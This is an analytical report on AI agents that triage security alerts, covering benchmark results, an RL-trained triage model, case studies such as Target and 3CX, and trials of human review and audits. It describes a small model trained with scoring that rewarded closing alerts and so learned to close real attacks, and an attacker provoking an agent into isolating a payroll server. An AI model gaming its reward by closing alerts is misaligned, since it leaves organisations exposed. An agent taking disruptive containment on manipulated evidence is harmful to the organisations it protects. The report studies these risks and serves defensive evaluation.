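The test covered two simulated days with a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday, all of which produce unusual but harmless activity. After the learning period there were 114 alerts, covering 39 of the 73 attacks. The other 34 attacks raised no alert, so triage could not have found them. For 59 of the alerts, the model received records that included part of an attack.

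| Triage | False alarms a day | Attack alerts closed | Attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, with rare and severe signals sent straight to analysts | 2.0 | 22 of 59 | 9 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

When the two models were used on every alert, they removed about 90% of the false alarms but lost 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. The third arrangement closed one more attack alert than plain Gemini 4 but lost three fewer attacks, presumably because more of the attacks had another alert that stayed open. The 39 attacks had only 65 alerts between them.

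These errors need a different explanation from those in ALERT-BENCH, because here the models did not have to search, and part of the attack was in the text they read. They often had the right records but judged them harmless. Every event they cited was in the evidence, and in the real attacks, 56% of the events cited by flash-lite and 68% of those cited by Gemini 4 belonged to the attack.

Background information helped the agents judge alerts. When Canale removed details such as each employee's role, team and usual hours, flash-lite's recall over all 73 attacks fell from 30% to 21%, with no change in false alarms. With search tools, Gemini 4 closed fewer real attacks but passed on nearly three times as many false alarms.

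The results come from a single two-day simulation with only 39 detected attacks, so the difference between 9 and 12 lost attacks could easily be due to chance. Attacks were also unrealistically common (57% of the alerts concerned one), but many were less obvious than a website scan.

### Training that rewards closing

Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to triage alerts, first with supervised training on alerts labeled with the correct answers and then with reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model answered each alert eight times, a program scored the answers, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

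To test the model on unfamiliar attacks, Canale left ten attack types out of its training and then gave it 83 alerts about those types.

| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed | Unseen attack alerts closed | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass through the examples | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Supervised, two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |
| One pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% | 94–99% |

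All six reinforcement learning runs made the model close more real attacks, and the effect was largest for attacks it had never seen. A second pass of supervised training made it close fewer real attacks but just as many false alarms.

The scoring may explain this. Apart from smaller rewards for citing the right events, the model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. It earned half a point for sending an attack for review and nothing for sending a false alarm. If the probability of an attack is p, closing scores (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, on average, while review scores 0.5p. Closing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 40%. In the earlier example, a 0.4% chance of an attack was enough to justify isolating a laptop. This scoring favored closing alerts that were up to a hundred times more likely to be attacks.

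Canale tested the explanation by raising the penalty for closing an attack to 5 points, which lowers the break-even probability to about 15%. Closures of unseen attacks fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 68% to 70% in another. The learning method may have reduced the effect of the larger penalty, because it scores each answer relative to the other seven. If all eight answers either close the alert or send it for review, a larger penalty widens the gap between the two scores, but the method then scales that gap back to a standard size.

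So the cause is uncertain, and the result is narrower than its consistency across six runs suggests, because 56 of the 83 unseen alerts concerned one type of attack, the use of emergency access when there was no incident. When Canale included all the attack types in training, one run of reinforcement learning reduced wrong closures from 27% to 16%. An organisation that trains its own triage model would be wise to keep some attack types out of training and test on those, because results on familiar attacks can look good even when the model closes most of the new ones.

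### A benchmark with 97% detection

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built at Amazon Web Services on 794 simulated cloud incidents. Averaged over ten runs, the agent recognised 97.1% of the 475 attacks, missing 14, and rejected 73.4% of the 319 false alarms. The paper estimates that experienced human analysts recognise 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms, but those estimates come from a security operations centre's operational data, not from the same incidents.

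The AWS agent and ALERT-BENCH's Direct-Prompt agent made opposite trade-offs between missed attacks and false alarms. The AWS agent missed only 2.9% of attacks but wrongly escalated 26.6% of harmless cases, while Direct-Prompt missed 40.4% of attacks and wrongly escalated 0.1% of harmless cases. In a SOC where 2% of alerts concern attacks, an agent with the AWS agent's error rates would send 28% of all alerts to analysts, and only about 7% of those would be attacks. The benchmark's main score weights detecting attacks nine times as heavily as rejecting false alarms, which favours an agent that escalates when in doubt.

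The attack cases were also easier to prove. Begimher and colleagues ran real attack sequences in cloud accounts set up for the purpose. They sometimes started from a false alarm and added malicious actions to turn it into an attack, which guaranteed that the logs contained signs of one. Engineers rejected about 15% of the variations that a language model wrote, some because they left too little evidence. The harmless cases also contained clear proof that they were harmless. An investigator who keeps searching in these cases will find an answer, which is not guaranteed in a real SOC.

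The AWS agent tended to escalate when the logs had little detail. Its benchmark relies on CloudTrail, Amazon's record of actions in a cloud account, which does not show what programs do inside a machine. In cases about malicious files, the agent still caught 96.3% of attacks but rejected only 47.8% of false alarms. By contrast, GPT-4.1 in ALERT-BENCH usually closed the alert when records were missing.

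The high share of attacks (60%) cannot explain the good result by itself, because the share in Canale's test was almost the same and Gemini 4 missed 31% of the attacks there.

A smaller experiment isolates the effect of access to evidence. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* (2026) describes how the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment tested four models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Given an alert and a summary of the network logs, the models recognised none of the malicious cases. When the same models could choose from a set of prepared database searches, summarise the results and ask for another round if necessary, detection rose to 93% on average.

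GPT-5-mini caught every malicious case in 100 runs, but it also called every harmless case "uncertain". If uncertain alerts go to a person, the model escalates everything, like the useless system described in the first section. The experiment covered only one attack scenario, again against a web server, so it mainly shows that a model can fail completely when someone else has decided which evidence to summarise.

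### Results that hide the missed attacks

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) used records of real investigations at companies, unlike ALERT-BENCH and SIR-Bench. Its system divides the work among several agents. One picks the procedure that suits the alert, others gather evidence, and a final one writes the verdict. The system escalates an alert if any procedure requires it. Its F1 for alerts that needed action was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools and 0.61 for a model without tools. It took two and a half minutes per alert, more than three times as long as the single agent.

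The published results don't report recall separately, so it is unclear how many alerts CORTEX wrongly closed. Its F1 of 0.78 is compatible with any recall above 64%, so it could have missed up to 36% of the alerts that needed action. The paper also reports a "false-positive rate" of 14.2%, but calculates it from the alerts that CORTEX judged to need no action. Read literally, this figure would be the share of closed alerts that CORTEX should have escalated, which is a measure of missed threats.

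The procedures' fixed rules don't treat every attack as needing action. One rule requires escalating malicious code for PowerShell, a Windows administration tool, only if the user is an administrator. If an ordinary employee's account runs the same code, the rule requires no action, so an agent can follow it perfectly and still close an alert about a real attack.

### What 99.7% agreement can hide

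Around the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Stellar Cyber claimed that its software agreed with human analysts on 99.7% of verdicts. The announcement, in Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*, says the software evaluated 138,475 real alerts over 124 days of customer trials. It calls the study independent but does not name who conducted it, and the data came from the customers' end-of-trial reports.

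The published counts are inconsistent. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* reports that the software closed 8,047 alerts, or 64% of its verdicts, and escalated 1,875. That implies about 12,500 verdicts, or 9% of the 138,475 alerts evaluated. Stellar Cyber's own press release applies the 64% to all the alerts evaluated, which would mean about 88,600 closures. Perhaps the software merged many alerts into one case before giving a verdict, or gave most alerts no verdict, but neither source explains the difference.

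If the 99.7% refers to the 12,500 verdicts, analysts disagreed with about 38 of them. If they also confirmed all 1,875 escalations as real threats, the software missed at most about 2% of the threats the analysts recognised, which would be a very good result.

But that total could consist mostly of one common, easily recognised kind of threat. In the announcement, Stellar Cyber says it trained its models on phishing patterns and discusses the growing number of threats that employees report, so many of the alerts may have been about suspicious emails. If 20 of the 12,500 verdicts concerned an intruder already inside the network, software that closed all 20 could still agree with the analysts 99.8% of the time. To rule this out, Stellar Cyber would have to publish how many attacks of each kind there were and how many of each the software closed.

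Measuring agreement also assumes the analysts' verdicts are correct. It is unclear from the announcement whether they judged each alert before seeing the software's answer, and an analyst who has already read "false positive" may accept it. Analysts who judge alerts independently also make mistakes, and when they and the software close the same real attack, it counts as agreement. CrowdStrike reports more than 98% agreement between its Charlotte AI and its own analysts, after training the system on millions of real triage decisions. A system trained on past decisions can also learn the mistakes in them, which would raise its agreement score.

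## How does one wrong verdict become a missed intrusion or a harmful response?

An intruder who steals a password, copies a mailbox and moves to a server may raise an alert at each step, so the SOC can still catch the attack if an agent wrongly closes some of these alerts. The number of attacks the SOC misses depends on whether the agent tends to misjudge alerts from the same attack together, and on what people and software do with each verdict.

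### Five chances or one

Suppose an attack raises five alerts and the agent has a 40% chance of wrongly closing each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that it closes all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If all five errors have the same cause, such as a log that never reached the SIEM, the agent closes either every alert or none, and the SOC misses the attack 40% of the time.

A cause that affects only some attacks is nearly as bad. Suppose the missing log matters in 30% of attacks, and the agent closes every alert about them. In the other 70%, it closes each alert independently with a one-in-seven chance. It still closes 40% of attack alerts overall, but it now misses just over 30% of attacks.

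Five alerts may also be too many to expect, since the detected attacks in Canale's simulated company averaged fewer than two each.

ALERT-BENCH, the replayed attack on which Tsegai and colleagues tested five agent designs, allows a partial check of whether errors are independent. The check is partial because it compares five designs on the same alert rather than one agent on several alerts, but it shows whether one wrong verdict makes others more likely. The five designs had 26 misses in common among the 225 attack alerts. Multiplying their miss rates gives 4.1%, so independent errors would have produced about nine shared misses. The table's first and last columns are calculated from the published miss counts, and only the middle column is a finding of the study.

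| Attack alerts (of 225) | If errors were independent | Observed | If errors overlapped as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all five designs | 9 | 26 | 91 |
| Escalated by all five designs | 4 | 32 | 67 |

The designs therefore shared some of their errors, partly because some alerts were harder for all of them. Twenty of the 26 came from the scan for weaknesses in WordPress, where the best design caught only half of the alerts. All five designs missed the same 21% of the WordPress alerts but only 3% of those from directory enumeration, so an attacker who used the WordPress scan would have been much more likely to go undetected than the averages suggest. Two of the 26 were among the three attack alerts whose log lines matched harmless ones.

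Because the five designs shared one model, the experiment can't show how much of the overlap would disappear if the agents used different ones.

### What a vote can correct

Having several agents vote helps only if each agent is right more often than wrong. If three independent agents each miss 40% of attack alerts, the majority misses 35%, a small gain for three times the work. If each misses 51.6%, as the ReAct design did, the majority misses 52.3%. Self-Consistency, which uses majority voting, missed 54.2%.

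Escalating an alert whenever any agent recommends it misses far fewer attacks. If three independent agents each miss 40% of attacks, this rule misses 6.4%. Applied to the five designs in ALERT-BENCH, it would have escalated 199 attack alerts, compared with 134 for the best single design. It would also have escalated 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, because the designs rarely raised the same false alarm. In a SOC where 2% of alerts concern attacks, only about 11% of the escalations would be real attacks.

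Voting can't make up for evidence that none of the agents looked at. In a second scenario, Tsegai and colleagues tested a design in which one agent investigates, another challenges its conclusion and a third decides. The design missed one of about 20 attack alerts. The investigating agent had searched for a web path that the attacker's scan requested only once, so it found only the original alert. All three agents then agreed on a verdict based on that incomplete evidence.

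Direct-Prompt and ReAct both found records for 120 of the attack alerts, and they escalated similar numbers of those: Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct 79. Different searches may therefore add more than extra opinions.

### Repeated warnings at Target

People also make errors that share a cause. The 2013 theft from Target triggered several correct alerts, and the company's staff acted on none of them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) gives a timeline, which the committee's staff compiled from press coverage and expert analyses before Target had finished its own investigation.

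The intruders entered Target's network on 12 November, apparently with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Around 28 November, Target's Symantec antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server. On 30 November the intruders installed three variants of a program for moving stolen card data out of the network, and they updated the program twice around midnight on 2 December. Target's newer FireEye detection tool raised an urgent alert at each installation, which would make five alerts in three days counting the updates, and it implicated the same server as Symantec's software.

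The intruders began moving data out on 2 December, so the first of these alerts came in time to prevent the theft. The Justice Department told Target about the breach ten days later. *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (Schneier, 2014) quotes a Bloomberg Businessweek report that the company's investigators went back through the logs and found the alerts only after that notification. By then the intruders had taken the details of 40 million cards.

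If Target's staff had a 40% chance of ignoring each of the five alerts, independently of the others, they would have ignored all five about 1% of the time. A shared cause is more likely. At least one alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff thought analysts might have dismissed it as a false positive if the tool often raised alarms. If so, the same habit would have applied to the other four.

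An AI agent would have had time to read the alerts, and it might have noticed that two products had flagged the same server. But it could have made the same mistake if it had learned from a history in which analysts closed every alert with that name. Reaching the right verdict and escalating the alarm would not have been enough either, because Target's team in Bangalore did both and the outcome did not change.

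### How one conclusion affects the next

One error can also cause others. A wrong verdict may remove context from the rest of an incident, become evidence for another agent, turn into a rule or training example, or trigger a harmful response.

Suppose an agent closes an alert about a foreign login because the employee's calendar says she is at a conference. Two days later, her account downloads 4,000 files, which triggers a second alert. If 2% of such download alerts come from attacks, and a suspicious foreign login beforehand is 20 times as common in attacks as in harmless cases, there is a 29% chance that the two events are part of an attack. An agent that sees only open alerts will judge the download alone and put the chance at 2%. Showing it the closed alert might not help if the verdict "employee travelling" is included, since the agent could assume the download was part of the trip.

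In the Russian opinion article *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, Antipov (2026) argues that closing an alert and ending an investigation are different decisions. A SOC may be right to close one false alert while related events still need checking, so it should keep alerts linked to the incident they belong to. In *AI-led security centres warned over missed threats*, Lagonsin (2026) reports a similar warning from the vendor Secure.com about low-severity events that matter only as stages of a longer attack. The article does not measure how often agents close such events by mistake.

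In CORTEX, Wei and colleagues gave the agents a fresh context for every alert. This stops a mistaken conclusion about one alert from influencing the next, but the agents also lose anything suspicious they found earlier and have to search for it again.

Within a single investigation, agents often treat each other's summaries as evidence. For example, one agent might search under the wrong computer name and report "no related activity found". A second agent, which summarises the case, then writes that the computer shows no related activity. A third concludes that the incident was limited to one login and closes it. Each agent draws a stronger conclusion than the one before, although none has added any evidence since the failed search.

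Tsegai and colleagues note that in most multi-agent systems, all the agents read and add to a shared record. They cite earlier studies in which agents conformed to previous answers and an early error spread through this record. Those studies used general reasoning tasks, so they make the problem plausible in a SOC but don't show how common it is there.

### A false all-clear at 3CX

In March 2023, attackers hid malicious code in the desktop app of 3CX, a maker of telephone software with more than 600,000 business customers. According to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*, products from the security company SentinelOne began detecting the app's suspicious behaviour on 22 March and blocked it automatically. When some customers reported this on 3CX's forum, moderators appeared to attribute the detections to an error by SentinelOne and advised them to contact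 that company. The attack became public a week later, when another security company, CrowdStrike, published its findings.

3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, explained the delay in CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*. He said security products flagged this kind of software quite frequently, so the company did not take the warning very seriously. Staff uploaded the app to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines. None flagged it, and "we just left it at that", Galea said. According to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), he told The Register by email that the company repeated the check a few days later and got the same result.

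3CX learned little from the second check, because it ran the same kind of file through the same service. 3CX's own scans had also found nothing, and Apple had checked the Mac version for malware and approved it. But all of these checks examined the software before or apart from its use on a customer's computer, whereas SentinelOne had reacted to what the app did when it ran. Several scans can therefore miss the same problem, as can several agents.

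Help Net Security's *3CX customers targeted via trojanized desktop app* (2023) reports that products from four security companies had flagged the file before CrowdStrike's announcement, and that 3CX said the detections were wrong. 3CX had to weigh them against the clean scans, and its experience of false alarms gave it reason to trust the scans.

Huntress, a security company that analysed the malware, found that part of it waited seven days before contacting the attackers' servers. A customer who looked for further signs of an attack on the first day could therefore have found no suspicious connections, even though the infected app was already on the computer.

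An AI agent could easily make the same decisions these people did. Automated investigations commonly look up a file on VirusTotal, and an agent that treats a clean result as proof that the file is safe would reach Galea's conclusion in seconds. An agent with web access might also find the forum moderators' answers and accept them as the supplier's expert opinion. Thousands of customers could then close the alert for the same reason, even though each had its own agent and logs.

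According to NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, the malware collected system information and passwords saved in browsers, and in some cases the attackers then operated directly inside victims' systems. 3CX now asks customers to post security warnings in its *Security / Anti Virus Alerts* forum section, where staff pass them to the company whose product raised them.

### From a closed alert to a permanent exception

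During the 3CX attack, the security company Elastic warned customers not to add alerts about the app to their exception lists. A security product ignores the programs or behaviour on its exception list. Administrators use the list to stop a false alarm from recurring, so a customer who believed the moderators' claim that the alerts were false had a good reason to add the app.

An exception can undo the benefit of independent errors. In the example of five alerts, suppose closing the first also creates an exception covering the other four. The agent still has a 60% chance of escalating the first alert, but if it fails, it never sees the rest. The probability of missing the attack rises from 1% back to 40%, even though its errors are still independent. An expiry date on the exception would limit the damage, because alerts arriving after that date would reach the agent again.

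A wrong closure can have a similar effect if it is used as training data. Suppose a SOC trains a new model on 10,000 past verdicts, 200 of them about real attacks. If the agent closed every harmless alert and 40% of the attack alerts, 80 of its 9,880 closures are wrong. More than 99% of the examples labelled harmless are correct, but 40% of the attacks are mislabelled. A model that learned to repeat these mistakes would score higher than one that avoided them if the test used the same labels.

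Labels can also hide uncertainty. The records that Wei and colleagues used divide alerts into those that need action and those that don't, and the second group includes "undetermined" alerts, which had insufficient evidence. If a SOC trained a model on only the two broad labels, the model would learn from undetermined alerts as if someone had found them harmless.

### When the response does the damage

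Security products do flag harmless software, so the experience that misled 3CX was real. Ullrich points out in *Comment* that in the same week Microsoft Defender, the security software built into Windows, wrongly flagged many Zoom web addresses as malicious. A SOC that acted automatically on every such warning would have protected itself from the 3CX app but also cut off its employees' Zoom meetings.

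Defender had caused a more lasting problem two months earlier, which Woodgate (2023) describes for Microsoft in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*. One of Defender's rules was meant to stop macros, small programs inside Office documents, from calling certain Windows functions. After an update on 13 January 2023, the rule also matched and deleted harmless files, mostly the shortcut icons people click to open their programs. This affected only customers who had set the rule to block activity.

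Microsoft soon issued a corrected update, but it did not restore the deleted shortcuts, and administrators had to follow separate instructions to recreate them. Similarly, correcting an AI agent's wrong verdict would not necessarily restore the files it had deleted or the accounts it had disabled.

The Defender fault was in a fixed rule, not a language model, but it illustrates how a shared error can harm many computers at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers, and its security software has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake on each one every day. If the mistakes are independent, the help desk repairs about one computer a day. If they all come from one faulty update, the daily average is the same, but the company can expect nearly three years without trouble before losing all 1,000 computers in one morning. An agent could cause the same kind of mass failure by applying one wrong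 conclusion to every computer running the same program.

The harm also depends on what each machine does. Antipov notes that the same suspicious activity calls for different responses on an employee's laptop, a backup server and a system that handles payments. An agent that doesn't know what a machine does could stop the company's sales, or cut off its backups when the company needs them.

Containment can also destroy evidence. Restarting a computer erases its working memory, which may hold the only trace of an intruder's program, and wiping the disk removes most of what is left. If an agent wipes the wrong laptop and records the threat as removed, the SOC loses that laptop's records and stops looking while the intruder is still on another machine. By contrast, Target's investigators could still find the ignored alerts in the logs afterwards.

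### Provoking the response

An attacker can deliberately cause a harmful response by making legitimate activity look hostile. The simplest method needs no access to the company's systems. Many organisations lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows an employee's user name can lock her out by repeatedly entering wrong ones. An agent that disabled whichever account an alert named would let an attacker do the same, because a failed login identifies the targeted account, not the attacker.

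An attacker with some access could aim at something more valuable. Suppose he controls one employee's laptop and knows that the SOC's agent isolates machines that appear infected. He copies well-known malware to a shared folder on the payroll server, then repeatedly connects to the server from the laptop. The agent finds the file and the connections and isolates the server on payday. Every record it read was accurate. The malware never ran on the server, but an agent that didn't check this could easily conclude that it had.

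A low threshold for action makes it easier for an attacker to trigger needless responses. In the earlier cost example, a 0.4% chance of an attack justified isolating a laptop, assuming that harmless laptops look suspicious only by accident. An attacker who made 50 harmless laptops look suspicious enough to isolate would cost the company $100,000, at $2,000 each, and could do it again the next day.

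Besides the interruption, the attacker may want to weaken the company's defenses. Isolating a log server would leave the SOC with less evidence of what he did next, and disabling an analyst's account would slow the investigation. Repeated false responses could also persuade the company to turn off automatic containment, as Target's security staff had done before the theft.

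## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

A person who checks an AI's verdict before the SOC acts on it could stop both wrong closures and harmful responses. Many SOCs that use AI require such a check before closing an alert. The check helps only if the person notices when the verdict is wrong, and experiments in several professions have found that people often don't.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. This bias leads to two kinds of error, a distinction Liu and Gao take from research on human operators. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

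A triage agent can lead an analyst into errors of both commission and omission. If it labels an attacker's login "employee travelling" and the analyst approves the closure, she makes an error of commission. If its summary leaves out a new mail-forwarding rule and she reads nothing else, she misses the rule, which is an error of omission.

Some of the largest effects come from medicine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI that were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

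Other studies found smaller effects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks like their own, and the other studies with such experts found much weaker evidence of bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds of following wrong AI advice than the general public. Results from students or crowd workers may therefore exaggerate the problem in a SOC, and experiments with security analysts are the best guide.

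### A trial with planted mistakes

Microsoft ran such an experiment on its own product, an agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), written by a Microsoft employee, reports the results.

The trial randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. The 52 analysts in the control group worked without the agent and saw the emails in random order. Another 56 analysts saw the agent's verdict and explanation for each email, with the emails it called malicious first. The other 59 got the emails in that same order but did not know that an AI had chosen it.

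The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono created two mistakes for each analyst's queue by labeling one malicious email "not malicious" and one harmless email "malicious". Each false verdict came with a believable explanation. For example, a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 came with the explanation the agent had written for a real Microsoft 365 message. Analysts who saw the verdicts also learned that roughly 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and 95% of the "not malicious" ones were correct.

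The table shows how often analysts judged each kind of email correctly.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Correct | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Wrongly "malicious" | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious | Wrongly "not malicious" | 54% | 83% |

When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group. Each analyst saw only one such email, so these figures are about 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52. Even so, chance would rarely produce a gap this large (p = 0.001).

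Trusting the agent also reduced false alarms. The control group called 35% of the harmless emails malicious, while analysts who saw a correct verdict did so only 14% of the time. Over a queue of 25 emails, seeing the verdicts prevented about four false alarms and caused about 0.29 extra missed attacks, or one missed attack for every 14 false alarms avoided. The trial paid analysts partly by a score that gave four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless email, so it made sense for them to trust the agent. It would not make sense for a SOC in which a missed attack does more than 14 times as much harm as a false alarm.

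Bono also concludes that analysts did not simply approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts, since they spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. The evidence is weaker for wrong "malicious" verdicts. Analysts who saw these verdicts accepted 54% of them, and the control group made the same mistake 48% of the time. The sample was so small that the true effect could be anywhere from a modest reduction in errors to an increase of more than 20 percentage points. That uncertainty matters if a SOC relies on human approval before containment.

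The planted mistakes may differ from real ones. Bono made them from emails the agent had judged correctly, but an agent's real mistakes probably involve emails that are harder for both agents and people to judge.

### Who should read the emails marked harmless?

The trial's best-known result is Bono's calculation that analysts with the agent would find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono assumed that the agent closes every email it calls harmless, as the product does, and that analysts read only the rest, but no analyst in the trial worked this way.

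Bono attributes 83% of the gain to closing harmless emails automatically, which shortens the queue, and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. About 12% of the reported emails were malicious, so a perfect agent would leave only malicious emails in the queue. That alone would make them 8.5 times as common there.

The 6.5 figure also assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. Bono says that precision and recall of 80% are close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. At those levels the speedup is 5.0 times, and it falls to 3.1 times if 20% of the emails are malicious, though both are still large improvements.

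Bono recommends closing the emails automatically because analysts tend to agree with the agent about them, so reading them takes time and adds little protection. A critic could argue from the same result that human review of "harmless" verdicts is a weak safeguard, and that removing it leaves nothing to catch the agent's mistakes.

The published figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose employees report 100 malicious emails and the agent recognises 80 of them. Analysts confirm 88% of those, or about 70. If the agent closes the other 20 automatically, the SOC finds only those 70 attacks. If analysts read the 20 with the agent's wrong verdict attached, they find 11 more, for a total of 81. If they read them without the verdict and do as well as the control group, they find 17 more, for a total of 87.

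So even careless review would prevent more than a third of the 30 misses. But it would be slow. An analyst with the agent needed about 1.8 minutes for a harmless email. (Bono's table labels the times as seconds, but the totals make sense only in minutes.) In the trial's queues, one in 20 of the emails marked harmless was malicious, so finding one more attack this way would take a little over an hour. Whether that time is well spent depends on how often such an email would have let a thief into the company.

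Bono's claim that automatic closing does not reduce protection is too strong. With the more realistic error rates, recall was 70%, compared with 79% in the control group. Adjusting for the analysts' experience narrowed the gap to 4 points, which was not statistically significant. But a trial of this size could easily miss a real loss, and 4 points exceeds the 3-point margin that Bono suggests is acceptable.

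The calculation also shows that even with a perfect agent, the SOC would miss 12% of the attacks because analysts would reject the agent's correct "malicious" verdicts.

### A trial that did not plant mistakes

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports a trial of another product, Dropzone AI's investigation agent. The alliance, an industry association, randomly assigned 148 people who worked in SOCs or incident response to investigate two alerts with or without the agent. One concerned access to files stored in Amazon's cloud, and the other repeated failed logins to Microsoft accounts.

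In Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), participants had to decide whether each of two alerts needed further action. With the AI agent, 97% were right about the cloud storage alert, compared with 68% without it. For the failed logins, the figures were 85% and 63%. Participants with the agent were also 45% faster on one alert and 61% faster on the other.

Dropzone AI, whose product did so well, had a part in the study. In its press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) presents the report as a joint publication with Dropzone, but also says that Dropzone is a corporate member that supports the project and has no influence on the content. Dropzone now uses the results in its marketing (*CSA Benchmark Study First Proof of AI's Real Impact in the SOC*).

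The trial measures how much analysts benefit from a helpful agent. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) quotes the report's description of investigations in which people must "validate a malicious finding". In their accounts of the trial, neither the alliance nor Dropzone mentions giving anyone a wrong verdict. If the agent was right about both alerts, an analyst who copied its answers would have scored 100%, so the trial can't show whether analysts used good judgment or simply trusted the agent.

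Analysts with and without the agent rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, which Virtualization Review takes as a sign that the agent did not create false assurance. But about a third of the unassisted analysts were wrong, so an analyst's confidence is poor evidence that she has checked a verdict properly.

In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, one focus group made security decisions with a language model and the other without one. The model improved routine decisions but increased automation bias, especially among users rated as less resilient. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) adds that users sometimes followed wrong suggestions when they had to match defences to complex attacks. The study was exploratory, so it supports the general pattern but doesn't reliably measure how often this happens.

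### Displaying the AI's confidence

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) argue in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* that a SOC can make matters worse by displaying the AI's raw confidence score to prevent blind trust, because an analyst may wait for a high score even when a missed attack would do far more harm than a false alarm. They propose correcting the scores to match real frequencies and showing them with a recommendation that accounts for the harm each kind of error would do.

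They tested the idea on a public collection of network records, using two standard statistical classifiers. They turned each display into a fixed rule for escalating alerts. The third rule uses the cost formula explained earlier, so if a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, its threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

| Display | Rule for escalating | Missed attacks, logistic regression | Missed attacks, random forest |
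|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Score of at least 50% | 23,693 | 27,400 |
| Raw confidence | Score of at least 70% | 32,490 | 27,509 |
| Corrected confidence with a recommendation | Probability of at least 9% | 2,286 | 77 |

No person saw any of these displays. Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed that analysts who see a raw score escalate at 70%, and that those who see the recommendation follow it perfectly. The fall in missed attacks therefore comes mostly from the lower threshold, which also raised the random forest's false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007. They describe a 40-participant study to test the displays but have not run it.

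The proposed display also has a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts, defined as those with a probability between 45% and 55%. This rule has no effect because the display already recommends escalating every alert above 9%.

The simulation supports the narrower point that a SOC shouldn't leave analysts to guess what a score of 40% means for their decision. It is still unknown whether a better display makes analysts more careful.

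### Two ways to audit closed alerts

A SOC can also check closures afterwards, on a sample small enough for careful work. The two obvious audits measure different things.

In a random audit, analysts reinvestigate a sample of closures. Suppose they examine 300 of the month's 10,000 closures and find no attack. If 1% of all closures were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The SOC can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the month's closures were wrong.

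That still allows up to 100 attack alerts among the 10,000 closures. If the agent escalated another 100 attack alerts that month, it might have missed half of the attack alerts it received, despite the clean audit. To lower the limit to 10, analysts would have to examine about 3,000 closures without finding an attack, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each.

The 1% limit also depends on the auditors recognising every attack they see. If they read the agent's verdict first and miss 46% of the attacks, as analysts did in Microsoft's trial, there could be about 185 attack alerts among the closures even though the audit found none. Auditors should therefore judge each alert without seeing the agent's verdict, using evidence that the agent did not select.

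SecurityBrief UK reports that the security company Intezer looked for independent evidence after some alerts by scanning the computers directly, including their working memory. In 1.6% of the alerts it checked this way, the computer was still compromised although the security tools had recorded the threat as dealt with. Intezer sells this kind of investigation, and the alerts it scanned may not be typical.

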